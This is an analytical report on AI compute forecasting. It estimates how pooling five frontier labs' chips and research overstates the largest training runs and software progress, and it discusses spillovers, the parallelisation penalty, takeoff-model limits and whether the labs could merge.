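16 million × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds = 5.0 × 10^29 FLOP

This is how much 16-bit arithmetic the chips running in December 2025 could do in a year at full speed. Grok 4's compute is 0.1% of that total, a fifth of the share in the table.

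Most of the difference comes from two mismatches in the comparison. The table measures the chip capacity that runs take up, and training never uses a chip's full speed. At 30% utilisation, Grok 4 took up capacity that could have done 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 0.33% of the total. The world also had fewer chips when SpaceXAI trained Grok 4, which took up 0.6% of the annual capacity of the chips running in mid-2025.

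This is close to the 0.5% in the table, but it comes from the lab with the fewest chips of the five. That lab seems to have put about 14% of its fleet into final runs. If the other four labs put in 5% of theirs, as OpenAI's split implies, the pooling ratio for final runs would be just over 4.

Estimates of individual runs give a lower ratio. On Epoch's list of large models, the largest known runs of the same five labs add up to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, only 1.7 times Grok-3's total. But the list has no estimate for any Google model after 2023, and it probably misses other large runs too. Chip estimates are a better basis for the ratio because they cover all five labs at the same date.

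### How uncertain are the factors?

Moving one lab at a time to either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval gives pooling ratios from 2.8 to 3.9. The lowest comes from giving Google DeepMind 2.55 million H100e, which would make it the leader. The highest comes from giving Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.64 million. Unlikely combinations stretch the range further:

- If DeepMind is at the top of its interval and the other four labs are at the bottom of theirs, the ratio is 2.3.
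- If SpaceXAI has 0.7 million H100e and the other four labs have 1.25 million each, the ratio is 4.6.

Which labs are included matters about as much. Adding Chinese labs with a combined one million H100e, a generous guess, would raise the ratio from 3.5 to 4.1.

Errors in the estimates of rivals' fleets have little effect on the factor of 180. If Anthropic had 1.7 million H100e instead of 1.2 million, the pooling ratio would rise to 3.8, but the factor for chips outside the five labs would fall from 2.6 to 2.4. Their product would still be about 9, because it equals the world's chips divided by the leader's. It would fall to 6.3 if DeepMind led with 2.55 million H100e, and rise to about 10 if OpenAI had so few that DeepMind led with its median of 1.58 million. A longer delay between the sale of chips and their use would also lower the product, to 6.9 if 12 million H100e were running and OpenAI's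 fleet were unchanged.

The two steps inside the leading lab are the least certain. If R&D takes 66% of a lab's compute, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the factor for inference is 1.5 instead of 2. The factor of 10 for other R&D is based on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but it seems to have been between 3 and 4 at SpaceXAI, judging by Grok 4.

The range is wide even for MiniMax, which has published its R&D spending. Excluding the company's video models, Denain and Wu give a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5% for final runs' share of that spending, which corresponds to a factor between 4 and 16. They consider this estimate of the share too low because they excluded the video models' training from the final runs but could not exclude the research behind those models from the R&D total.

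The whole gap is a factor of about 30 if every step is at its lowest (6.3 × 1.5 × 3.4) and about 320 if every step is at its highest (10 × 2 × 16), so the leader's final runs would get between about 0.3% and 3% of the world's compute. The pooling ratio is much less uncertain, since it doesn't depend on how labs divide their compute as long as they all do it in roughly the same way.

### How many months is a factor of 3.5 worth?

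A ratio of 3.5 is about 0.55 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the yearly growth of the largest run turns it into time:

months = 12 × log(pooling ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew four to five times a year after 2018, as developers used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. The largest run takes about 11 months to grow by a factor of 3.5 at fourfold growth, and just over nine months at fivefold growth. Using pooling ratios from 2.8 to 3.9 widens the range to between eight and 12 months.

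Growth may have slowed since then, as no later model has a published compute estimate above Grok 4's. If the largest run only triples each year, overstating compute by a factor of 3.5 equals 14 months of growth, more than it would if growth were faster.

The nine to 11 months is how long the leader's run would take to reach the size of today's pooled total, not a forecast of how late the best model will arrive. A forecaster who starts from the actual size of Grok 4 has no pooling error to correct, no matter how many rivals SpaceXAI has.

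### Does the ratio cancel out?

The main objection to correcting for rivals is that a constant pooling ratio has no effect on growth. The leader's compute is the pool divided by the ratio, so with continuous growth rates:

growth of the leader's compute = growth of the pool − growth of the pooling ratio

If the ratio stays at 3.5, its growth is zero, and the leader's compute grows exactly as fast as the pool.

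A constant ratio also drops out of a model that a forecaster has calibrated on past training runs. Suppose the leader's run is 1 unit, the pool is 3.5 units, and both grow 4.5-fold a year. A forecaster thinks that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 100 times today's training compute, and that AI able to do all of them needs 10,000 times more than that. If she tracks the leader's run, her thresholds are 100 and 1 million units. If she tracks the pool, they are 350 and 3.5 million. In both cases, AI reaches the 20% threshold in about three years, and takeoff lasts about six more. (This leaves out the speed-up from AI doing research.)

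The objection is largely right about the speed of takeoff. Takeoff time depends on how much further compute has to grow and how fast it grows, so an error that multiplies every year's compute by the same factor doesn't change it.

A changing ratio does bias the result. If it halved from 3.5 to 1.75 during the forecaster's six-year takeoff, the leader's run would grow twice as much as the pool, and takeoff would be about five and a half months shorter than the pooled forecast. The ratio can't fall below 1, so even if one lab ended up with all the compute in the pool, takeoff would be only about ten months shorter at this growth rate. If the five labs became equal instead, the ratio would rise to 5 and takeoff would be about three months longer.

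The ratio for final runs can also change while each lab's share of the chips stays the same. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, labs may be able to keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grows more slowly, by giving training a larger share of it. The ratio would stay the same if every lab did this at the same pace, but it would fall from 3.5 to 1.8 if only OpenAI did, raising its final runs from 5% to 15% of its compute.

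### When does a constant ratio still matter?

A constant ratio doesn't cancel out when a model compares compute with a fixed number of FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after training on 10^32 FLOP of effective compute and all of them after 10^36. These thresholds draw on evidence such as the size of animal brains, so measuring today's compute as a pool would not raise them. Using pooled compute therefore has the same effect as lowering both thresholds by a factor of 3.5.

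In Davidson's simulations, the median date for full automation is 2043 if the median requirement is about 10^36 FLOP, and 2034 if it is about 10^31. Each order of magnitude therefore shifts the date by about two years, so an overstatement of 0.55 orders of magnitude would bring it forward by about one year. The growth of training runs gives a similar estimate of nine to 11 months.

The effect on takeoff speed is much smaller. The same change of five orders of magnitude shortened Davidson's median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years, so a change of 0.55 orders of magnitude would shorten it by less than two months. This is probably an overestimate, because lower requirements in his simulations tend to come with a smaller gap between 20% and 100% automation, and pooling doesn't change that gap. Comparing pooled compute with a fixed threshold therefore mainly makes the forecast dates wrong. Davidson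 avoids this error by using the fraction of world compute in a single run.

An upper limit on that fraction makes the problem more serious, because overestimating today's largest run then leads to underestimating takeoff speed. Grok 4's fraction is about 0.2%, which leaves room for 50-fold growth under the Full Takeoff Model's 10% limit. Someone who started from a pooled figure 3.5 times as high would leave room for only 14-fold growth and predict a slower takeoff.

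### What does the 10% limit assume?

In December 2025, OpenAI had 11% of the world's compute, so reaching the limit of 10% of a year's world compute would have taken nearly all of its chips for a year. Even if all five labs had combined their chips, a four-month run would have needed nearly 80% of them to reach that limit.

Low utilisation makes the limit even harder to reach. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures the world's compute as if every chip ran at full speed all year. In its example, a training run that uses 30% of the world's chips for four months reaches 10% of that total only if the chips run at full speed. At 30% utilisation, the run would reach 3%.

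Davidson calls the limit "somewhat aggressive". One of the two reasons he gives for the limit is that developers will have economic incentives to combine compute in large runs. This assumes that much of the division between labs won't exist.

The other reason is online learning, in which a model continues to train while people use it. If inference also counts as training, a lab no longer has to divide its compute between them, and the factor of 2 for inference disappears. But OpenAI's R&D and inference together used only about 11% of the world's compute, so even if experiments also counted as training, online learning would not get a lab of that size much past the limit.

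The cost of such a run also suggests an unusually dominant developer, or several working together. In Davidson's model, spending on the largest run can reach about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion today. That is 20 times what OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. He expects AI to be adding trillions of dollars a year to the economy by then, which would make larger budgets possible. In most of his simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before any run gets this expensive.

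### What would a lower limit do to takeoff?

A forecaster who expects the frontier to stay as split among labs as it was in 2025 could divide the limit by the pooling ratio, which gives about 2.9%. That is still a high limit for a company with users to serve, since OpenAI could have reached it by using nearly 80% of its chips for four months, again at full speed.

Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out the speed-up from AI doing research, gives a rough idea of the effect. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the fraction is rising and 0.4 once it reaches the limit. If the run reaches the limit during takeoff:

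years of takeoff = (gap − room for the fraction to grow) / 0.4

The gap and the room are both in orders of magnitude. If takeoff ends before the run reaches the limit, the length of takeoff is the gap divided by 0.7. Lowering the limit to 2.9% reduces the room by 0.55 orders of magnitude.

The table applies this to three cases. In the last, the fraction rises much faster, 100-fold in a year, which the *Takeoff speeds report* describes as conceivable with enough effort. At that rate, effective compute grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year until the run reaches the limit.

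| Gap in effective compute | Room under the 10% limit | Rise in the fraction | Takeoff with a 10% limit | Takeoff with a 2.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold a year | 7.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold a year | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold a year | 10 months | 16 months |

With Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold gap, the lower limit makes takeoff about 18% longer. Takeoff lengthens by the largest proportion in the last case, from less than a year to well over a year. Almost all the growth in that case comes from moving more of the world's chips into a single run, which rival labs would make difficult.

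The effect would probably be smaller in the full simulation. Davidson estimates that AI automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, so the extra 1.4 years in the first case would shrink to about seven months, compared with his best-guess takeoff of about five years. He also doesn't include the limit among the seven inputs he ranks as most important for takeoff speed. The top two are the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap. Running the simulation with a lower limit could still give a different answer, because slower growth in the largest run also delays AI's help with research.

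If the largest run reaches the limit before takeoff begins, a lower limit delays the start of takeoff but has little direct effect on its length. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year and the world's compute grows threefold, so the largest run's fraction of the world's compute would rise by a third to two thirds each year. Starting from 0.2% in mid-2025, it would reach 2.9% between 2030 and 2034, and 10% between 2033 and 2039.

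## How much of the rivals' research compute repeats the same work?

Nobody outside the labs knows how much their research overlaps, so any estimate is a range. A forecast that pools all five labs' R&D compute at the end of 2025 would overstate the speed of OpenAI's software progress by a factor of about 2.4 if OpenAI could use none of the other four labs' research, and by a factor of about 1.4 if it could use half. The usable share is probably between a tenth and a half, though the evidence is limited.

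Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so most of the compute in such a pool goes to experiments and other research. A rival's experiment helps the leading lab if the leader hasn't already done the same work and learns the result. Spillover (s) combines these two conditions. If 40% of the rivals' experiments test something new to the leader, and the leader learns half of those results in a form it can use, then s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

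### How large is the error from pooling research?

A lab's useful research input is its own compute plus the part of its rivals' research that helps it:

useful research input = own R&D compute + s × rivals' R&D compute

When s = 0, rivals' research compute is worth nothing to the lab, and when s = 1, a chip in a rival's research cluster is worth as much to the lab as one of its own. Pooling assumes that s = 1.

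Suppose every lab puts half its compute into R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025. By Epoch AI's chip estimates for December 2025, OpenAI then had 0.87 million H100e for R&D and the other four labs had 2.19 million, which makes a pool of 3.06 million. If s is 0.5, OpenAI's useful input is:

0.87 + 0.5 × 2.19 = 1.97 million H100e

The pool is 1.55 times as large (3.06 / 1.97). Software progress rises less than proportionally with research because of the parallelisation penalty. The Full Takeoff Model raises research input to the power 0.7 by default, so the forecaster overstates the rate of progress by a factor of 1.55^0.7, or about 1.4. The table repeats the calculation for other values of s, and for an exponent of 0.1, which a critic of the model prefers. These results are calculated from Epoch's figures, but Epoch didn't produce them.

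| Spillover (s) | Useful research input, million H100e | Pool ÷ useful input | Overstatement of progress, exponent 0.7 | Overstatement of progress, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.42 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 2.51 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

OpenAI may not have used the most research compute. Alphabet's spending suggests that Google DeepMind used about a million H100e for R&D, out of roughly 3.3 million at the five labs. With those figures, the overstatement at s = 0 would be 2.3 instead of 2.4.

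### Where does the parallelisation penalty come from?

The penalty comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form, the model is:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research and A is the efficiency of the algorithms so far. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. The parallelisation penalty λ describes how much more progress comes from doing more research at the same time. Doubling the research doubles the progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.62 (2^0.7) if λ is 0.7.

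λ can be below 1 partly because researchers repeat each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts this with making ordinary goods. A company that doubles all its inputs can produce at least twice as much by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is mostly worthless because anyone can use the first.

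Adding researchers in parallel has diminishing returns partly because they repeat each other's work, and partly because some research has to happen in order. A team can't design the second experiment until it has seen the result of the first. With λ at 0.7, ten researchers working for ten years make about twice as much progress as 100 researchers working for one year (10 × 10^0.7 = 50, compared with 100^0.7 = 25, if we ignore improvements getting harder to find). The part of the penalty that comes from having to work in order would remain even if every lab shared everything.

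A constant exponent may also be too simple. Under the Full Takeoff Model's default, every doubling of research adds the same 62%, however many researchers there already are. Trammell argues that models of technological progress have left out how well researchers can divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If one organisation can usefully run only so much research in parallel, a lab that suddenly had all five labs' compute might gain less than the formula predicts.

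### Does a faster rate of progress last?

The table shows how much the rate of progress is overstated at a given level of software. In Jones's model, this overstatement fades over time, because a forecaster who credits the leader with too much research also projects that its algorithms will improve too quickly, and further improvements then become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for estimating how quickly this happens. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. This means λ/β is about 1, so if λ is 0.7, β is too. A pooled forecast at s = 0 would then have software improving 2.4 times as fast as it really does at the start, about 1.4 times as fast after a year, and about 1.1 times as fast after two years.

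The head start remains after the extra speed has gone. The forecast would end up with software 3.5 times as efficient as the leader's, worth about 14 months of progress at a tripling each year. At s = 0.5 it would be about five months ahead. (This assumes that the labs' shares of research stay the same and leaves out AI speeding up the research.)

### Is an exponent of 0.7 too mild?

Davidson ranks the parallelisation penalty as the third most important input for takeoff speed. One critic of the Full Takeoff Model argues for a much harsher penalty, with an exponent near 0.1. Changing only this input moved the model's best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. With settings that produce faster progress, the delay was two or three years.

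The main evidence for the harsher penalty is Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 work on machine learning research. He estimated that doubling the impact of the first ten researchers would take about 2,060 more. That is 207 times as many people for twice the progress, which implies an exponent of about 0.13 (207^0.13 = 2). Sequeira and Neves surveyed estimates from many kinds of R&D and found an average of about 0.2.

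The critic also expects AI research to be unusually wasteful because rival companies pursue the same inventions, the United States and China run separate programmes, and excited investors fund hopeless projects. But companies in most industries duplicate each other's research and hide it from rivals, so it isn't obvious that AI should get a larger penalty than other fields.

The penalty may also be milder for AI researchers than for humans. When a field grows quickly, companies bid up salaries, so doubling spending doesn't double the number of researchers. Newer recruits may be less able than earlier ones. Both effects make extra research look less productive in the data, but neither would apply in the same way to a lab that ran twice as many copies of one AI model.

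A harsher penalty makes pooling the labs' research less of a problem. With an exponent of 0.1, even a forecaster who pooled it when there was no spillover between labs would overstate progress by only 13%, because extra research hardly helps whoever does it. The penalty doesn't change the error from pooling final training runs, which depends on the size of the largest run.

### When does a correction count duplication twice?

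A forecaster can easily correct for duplication that the data already include. Suppose the only lab in a field is joined by a second of the same size, and progress becomes 1.62 times as fast. One explanation is that the labs never repeat each other's work and λ is 0.7. Another is that λ is really 0.85 but the second lab adds only 77% as much useful research as the first:

1.77^0.85 = 1.62

Forecasters can't use the history of the whole field to tell these explanations apart. But a forecaster who combines the 0.7 from the first with the 77% from the second counts the overlap between the labs twice, once in the exponent and again in the spillover. She gets 1.77^0.7, or 1.49, and predicts less progress than the field made.

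An exponent estimated from a single lab's data would avoid this, because it would include only the repetition inside that lab. No lab has published such data. Until one does, using an industry-wide exponent with s below 1 probably overcorrects for rivals, and the safest use of the spillover formula is to compare cases, such as what would change if the labs became more secretive.

The same mistake can occur when estimating the speed of progress. Davidson fitted the returns to software research to past data that already include duplicated work. Dividing his model's current rate of software progress by 2.4 would therefore give a rate well below the one he fitted the model to match. The factor of 2.4 applies when someone measures research productivity at one lab and then uses it with the combined compute of all five.

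Cunningham and colleagues don't model rival labs separately. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, and get about 1. They measure efficiency using models from many developers, and research effort using staff numbers at frontier labs and the growth of the world's AI chips. Combining these sources doesn't bias the estimate as long as every lab's research grows at the same rate and s stays constant.

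A change in s would distort the estimate. Suppose each lab's research tripled every year for three years while growing secrecy cut s from 0.75 to 0.25. Total research would have grown 27-fold, but OpenAI's useful research would have grown only about 15-fold (27 × 1.42 / 2.51), or 2.5-fold a year. If software efficiency still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 1.2, but an estimate that ignored duplication would put it at 1.

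### What do rivals do to the feedback loop?

The return to research helps determine whether AI progress can accelerate without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that progress would accelerate this way if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent gain has been about 9% per point, which they think is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

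The 15% threshold applies to a single research effort. A lab that keeps its best model to itself speeds up only its own part of the research it benefits from. At s = 0.5, OpenAI's own compute would provide 44% of its useful research input (0.87 / 1.97). If the rivals' research continued as before, each point on the index would have to make OpenAI's researchers about 34% more productive (15% / 0.44) to have the same effect.

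The threshold would fall back towards 15% as OpenAI's research sped up and became a larger share of the useful total. If OpenAI released the model, or if the rivals had equally good ones, research would speed up at all the labs and the original 15% would be about right from the start. Spillovers therefore make it harder for one lab to begin accelerating alone, even though they make every lab's software better.

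### How quickly do results reach other labs?

The fastest examples of copying involve widely known breakthroughs. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, without publishing the details. Within seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train.

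Rivals may have copied OpenAI's o1 even faster. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Even if the rumour is true, two weeks would understate the delay, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

A delay reduces spillover even if every result gets out eventually. Rivals' research compute is growing, so the results that reach the leader today come from a time when the rivals were doing less research. If their research triples each year and all of it is new to the leader:

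s = 3^(−delay in months / 12)

A delay of three months gives an s of 0.76, and seven months gives 0.53. If the leader had already done 60% of the same work, these would fall to 0.30 and 0.21. The 60% is invented, because no lab has published a list of its experiments, but the example shows that s can be low even when the delay is short.

These famous cases probably overstate how well ordinary results spread. Once o1 existed, every rival knew that long reasoning worked and was worth copying. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after the first showed it was possible. Most experiments are less visible. A lab that spends a month on a training method that fails has no product to announce, and its rivals may well spend a month on the same method later.

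### Do published papers and staff moves help the leader?

The compute behind the best model depends on what the leader learns from everyone else, though most discussion of spillovers is about laggards learning from the leader. Epoch AI thinks knowledge flows both ways. The richest labs still read the academic literature, and rivals that release open models make copying easier. DeepSeek, for example, published a way to run models with less memory and a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute.

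Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while others have moved from universities and smaller companies to the richest labs. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for living costs. Many of the leading American labs are also in the San Francisco Bay Area, which makes it easier for their employees to meet and gossip.

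A small lab's results may still be of limited use to a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (discussed by Cunningham and colleagues) estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The value of an improvement can therefore depend on the size of the run. If a promising method has been tested only on a small model, a leading lab has to test it again on a bigger one before relying on it in a frontier run.

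### What about training on a rival's answers?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably the cheapest way to catch up. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, even 10 million would provide 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

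Distillation works best when the smaller model isn't much smaller than the one it learns from. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scores 33.8%. Allowing for such losses, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that it can cut compute tenfold.

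We can learn little about s for the leader from distillation. It passes on what a finished model can do, and a lab with the best model has less to gain from the answers of weaker ones. The leader might learn from a rival that is ahead in one subject, such as mathematics, but distillation mainly helps followers keep up.

### Is there any way to put a number on spillover?

MiniMax and Z.ai put only a small share of their R&D compute into final runs, which is a weak test. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that spillovers aren't enough to replace a company's own experiments. We can't get the exact value of s from it, because some of the other spending went on synthetic data, unreleased models and getting known methods to run, and the difference between the two companies is inconclusive.

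The formula can also be applied to a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If s were 0.5 for everyone, such a lab would have a useful research input of:

0.087 + 0.5 × 3.06 = 1.62 million H100e

OpenAI would have about 2.01 million, counting what it learned from the small lab. The small lab would then have about 80% of OpenAI's useful research input with only 10% of its research compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying can close so much of a tenfold gap. If Epoch AI is right, s is probably below 0.5, at least for small labs. The small lab would still have less training compute, so a gap between the two labs' finished models would not show whether copying can close that much of the research gap.

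Economists have measured spillovers in other industries. One estimate that Epoch AI cites is that when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. To turn this into a value of s, assume that a firm's market value is proportional to its useful research input. For a lab in OpenAI's position, a 2.5% rise would mean that rivals supply a quarter of its useful input:

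(s × 2.19) / (0.87 + s × 2.19) = 0.25, so s = 0.13

The full range of 2% to 3% gives an s of 0.10 to 0.17. This conversion is very rough, because market value depends on much more than research, and a rival's research can also take a firm's customers, which would hide some of the benefit. Epoch warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with gaps in compute.

The evidence fits an s of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 better than either extreme. Important discoveries spread too quickly for s to be near zero, and followers do too many of their own experiments for it to be near 1. With s in that range and an exponent of 0.7, pooling at first overstates the leader's rate of software progress by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. The upper half of the range is more plausible for methods that labs can see in a rival's product, and the lower half for everything else.

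### Is it useful for several labs to attack the same problem?

Research on the same problem isn't always duplication, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will work. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that when a project is very uncertain, it can be worth developing several designs at once and dropping the weaker ones as results come in.

Suppose three labs each try a different way of making models learn from less data, and each has a 40% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

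1 − 0.6^3 = 78%

The second attempt raises the chance by 24 percentage points, from 40% to 64%, and the third raises it by another 14.

A single lab could get the same 78% chance of success by trying the three methods one after another. It would use less compute because it could stop as soon as one worked, so on average it would need about two attempts (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96) instead of three. But if each attempt takes three months, it might need nine months, while three labs working in parallel would know after three. Parallel research uses about 50% more compute here and saves up to six months, which could be worthwhile in a fast-moving field.

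The 78% is the chance that at least one lab succeeds. The leading lab has only a 40% chance unless it learns what the others found. If it had an even chance of learning about a rival's success, its overall chance would be 59% (40% plus half of the 38% chance that it fails and a rival succeeds). Nelson's argument therefore supports adding up the labs' research only to the extent that their results spread.

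### What if the labs all choose the same approach?

Parallel attempts lose most of their value when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose the three labs choose the same method. There is a 50% chance that the method can work at all, and if it can, each lab has an 80% chance of getting it to work. Each lab still has a 40% chance of success (0.5 × 0.8), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now:

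0.5 × (1 − 0.2^3) = 50%

Two extra attempts with the same method raise the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, compared with 38 when the methods are different. They triple the compute and mostly protect against one lab making a mistake.

Frontier labs have reasons to make similar choices. They hire from the same group of researchers, read the same papers and compete on many of the same benchmarks. A failed frontier run is also very expensive, and Epoch AI suggests that the richest labs may therefore prefer proven recipes while labs with less compute take more risks on unusual ideas. If so, research at a small lab could be worth more to the leader per chip used than research at a large rival, provided the results hold at a larger scale.

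Using AI to do research could make the labs' choices more alike. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. One explanation is that they quickly ran out of easy-to-find improvements.

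If every lab's agents find the same easy improvements first, much of this new research will be duplicated no matter how well the labs keep their secrets. Giving the agents different problems would reduce the duplication, but rival labs have no shared list of who is working on what.

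## Could the duplicated compute be combined, and is it already concentrating?

If the five largest labs had merged at the end of 2025 and allocated their compute in the same proportions as OpenAI, their final training runs would have been about 3.5 times as large as OpenAI's. No such merger is under way. The five labs hold a growing share of the world's AI compute, but their combined compute was split among them about as evenly at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, so this growth hasn't reduced the duplication. The calculations below are this report's own, mostly from Epoch AI's figures.

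### What would a merged lab gain?

A merged lab could choose a different split, because it would no longer need five separate research programmes. Suppose it kept serving all five labs' users, ran only as many experiments as OpenAI did, and put the rest of its R&D compute into one final run:

3.06 million − 0.78 million = 2.28 million H100e

This is 26 times what OpenAI put into final runs. Over a year at 30% utilisation, those chips would do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 40 times Grok 4's total.

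That is an upper limit, because it treats the rivals' experiments as worthless and a run of this size would probably need more preparation than OpenAI's runs do. Much of the increase also comes from cutting other R&D, which a lab can do without merging. OpenAI could have made its own final runs up to ten times as large by spending its entire R&D budget on them.

### Can different chips at distant sites train one model?

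The five fleets use different chips. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use mainly Nvidia chips, DeepMind uses mainly Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. AMD made about a fifth of Meta's chips. Chips in a training run have to combine their results repeatedly, so slower ones hold up the rest, and software written for one make often needs rewriting for another.

*Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a mix of chip types made Colossus 1 unsuitable for training Grok. This can't have been true of every Grok model, because Colossus 1 was xAI's only large site when it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. However, xAI may have added some of the newer chips later.

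A merged lab could avoid much of the problem by giving different work to different chips. At least 3.2 million of the five labs' 6.13 million H100e were probably Nvidia's, assuming that Meta's frontier lab had the same mix as the rest of Meta. The merged lab could have kept those for R&D and served users on the others. Anthropic's software already distributes work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune article on the company's prospectus. That doesn't mean Anthropic has trained a single model on all four.

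The distance between sites is harder to work around. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one full exchange between two sites is 16 trillion bits. A link carrying a trillion bits per second would take 16 seconds to send that, and a training run may involve many thousands of exchanges. Developers can build faster links or let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, though the model may then learn less from the same number of operations.

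LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* claims that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two sites more than 10 miles away. LeoDex is a minor news site, so this is weak evidence. If the claim is true, the ageing network equipment that LeoDex also mentions is a more likely cause than the distance, since light crosses 10 miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

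Training across several sites is possible. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center, and OpenAI said the same about GPT-4.5 in 2025. GPT-4.5 appears to be the largest run a developer has publicly described this way, at somewhere between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each company used sites and software it had chosen itself, which is easier than combining the fleets of five rivals.

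### Could a lab train for longer instead?

A lab with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer, but only up to a point. Starting earlier means using older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. If a run has to finish on a fixed date, its value depends on its length in years, L:

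value = L × (3 × 1.35)^(−L)

In this simplified formula, the value is highest when L is 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch's median estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of about six to 14 months.

Suppose a merged lab trained a model in three months. OpenAI, using the same share of its smaller fleet, would have needed 10.5 months (3 × 3.5) to train the same model. It would have done better to start later with improved methods.

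Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach their maximum length around 2027. If the compute in the largest run has been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would grow about 3.2-fold a year (4.5 / 1.4) once runs stop getting longer. Labs could make up the difference by using more chips at once, including chips at several sites.

### Are there enough data and spare chips?

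A run with 3.5 times the compute would also need about 1.9 times as many tokens (√3.5) if the merged lab split the increase evenly between model size and training data. Combining the labs' data wouldn't necessarily provide that many, because much of it comes from the same public websites and books. Private data, such as records of how people use each lab's products, would overlap less.

Labs can also generate training data. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projects that the leading company will spend 20% of its compute on this in 2027, as much as on training runs. Generating data would therefore use some of the compute that a merger would free.

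A merged lab would still need most of the chips that now serve users. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing describes customer demand as greater than its available compute. The company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had to limit how much customers could use its models. A merged lab that moved chips from customers to training would lose revenue it needed to buy more chips.

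### Should governments combine the projects?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States and its allies should have a single project for all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, and his coauthor Rose Hadshar think centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but say they are very uncertain.

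The main compute argument for a single project is that it could use all the Western labs' chips. This might speed up American development and increase the US lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. A single project would also end the race between Western companies and might be easier to protect from spies.

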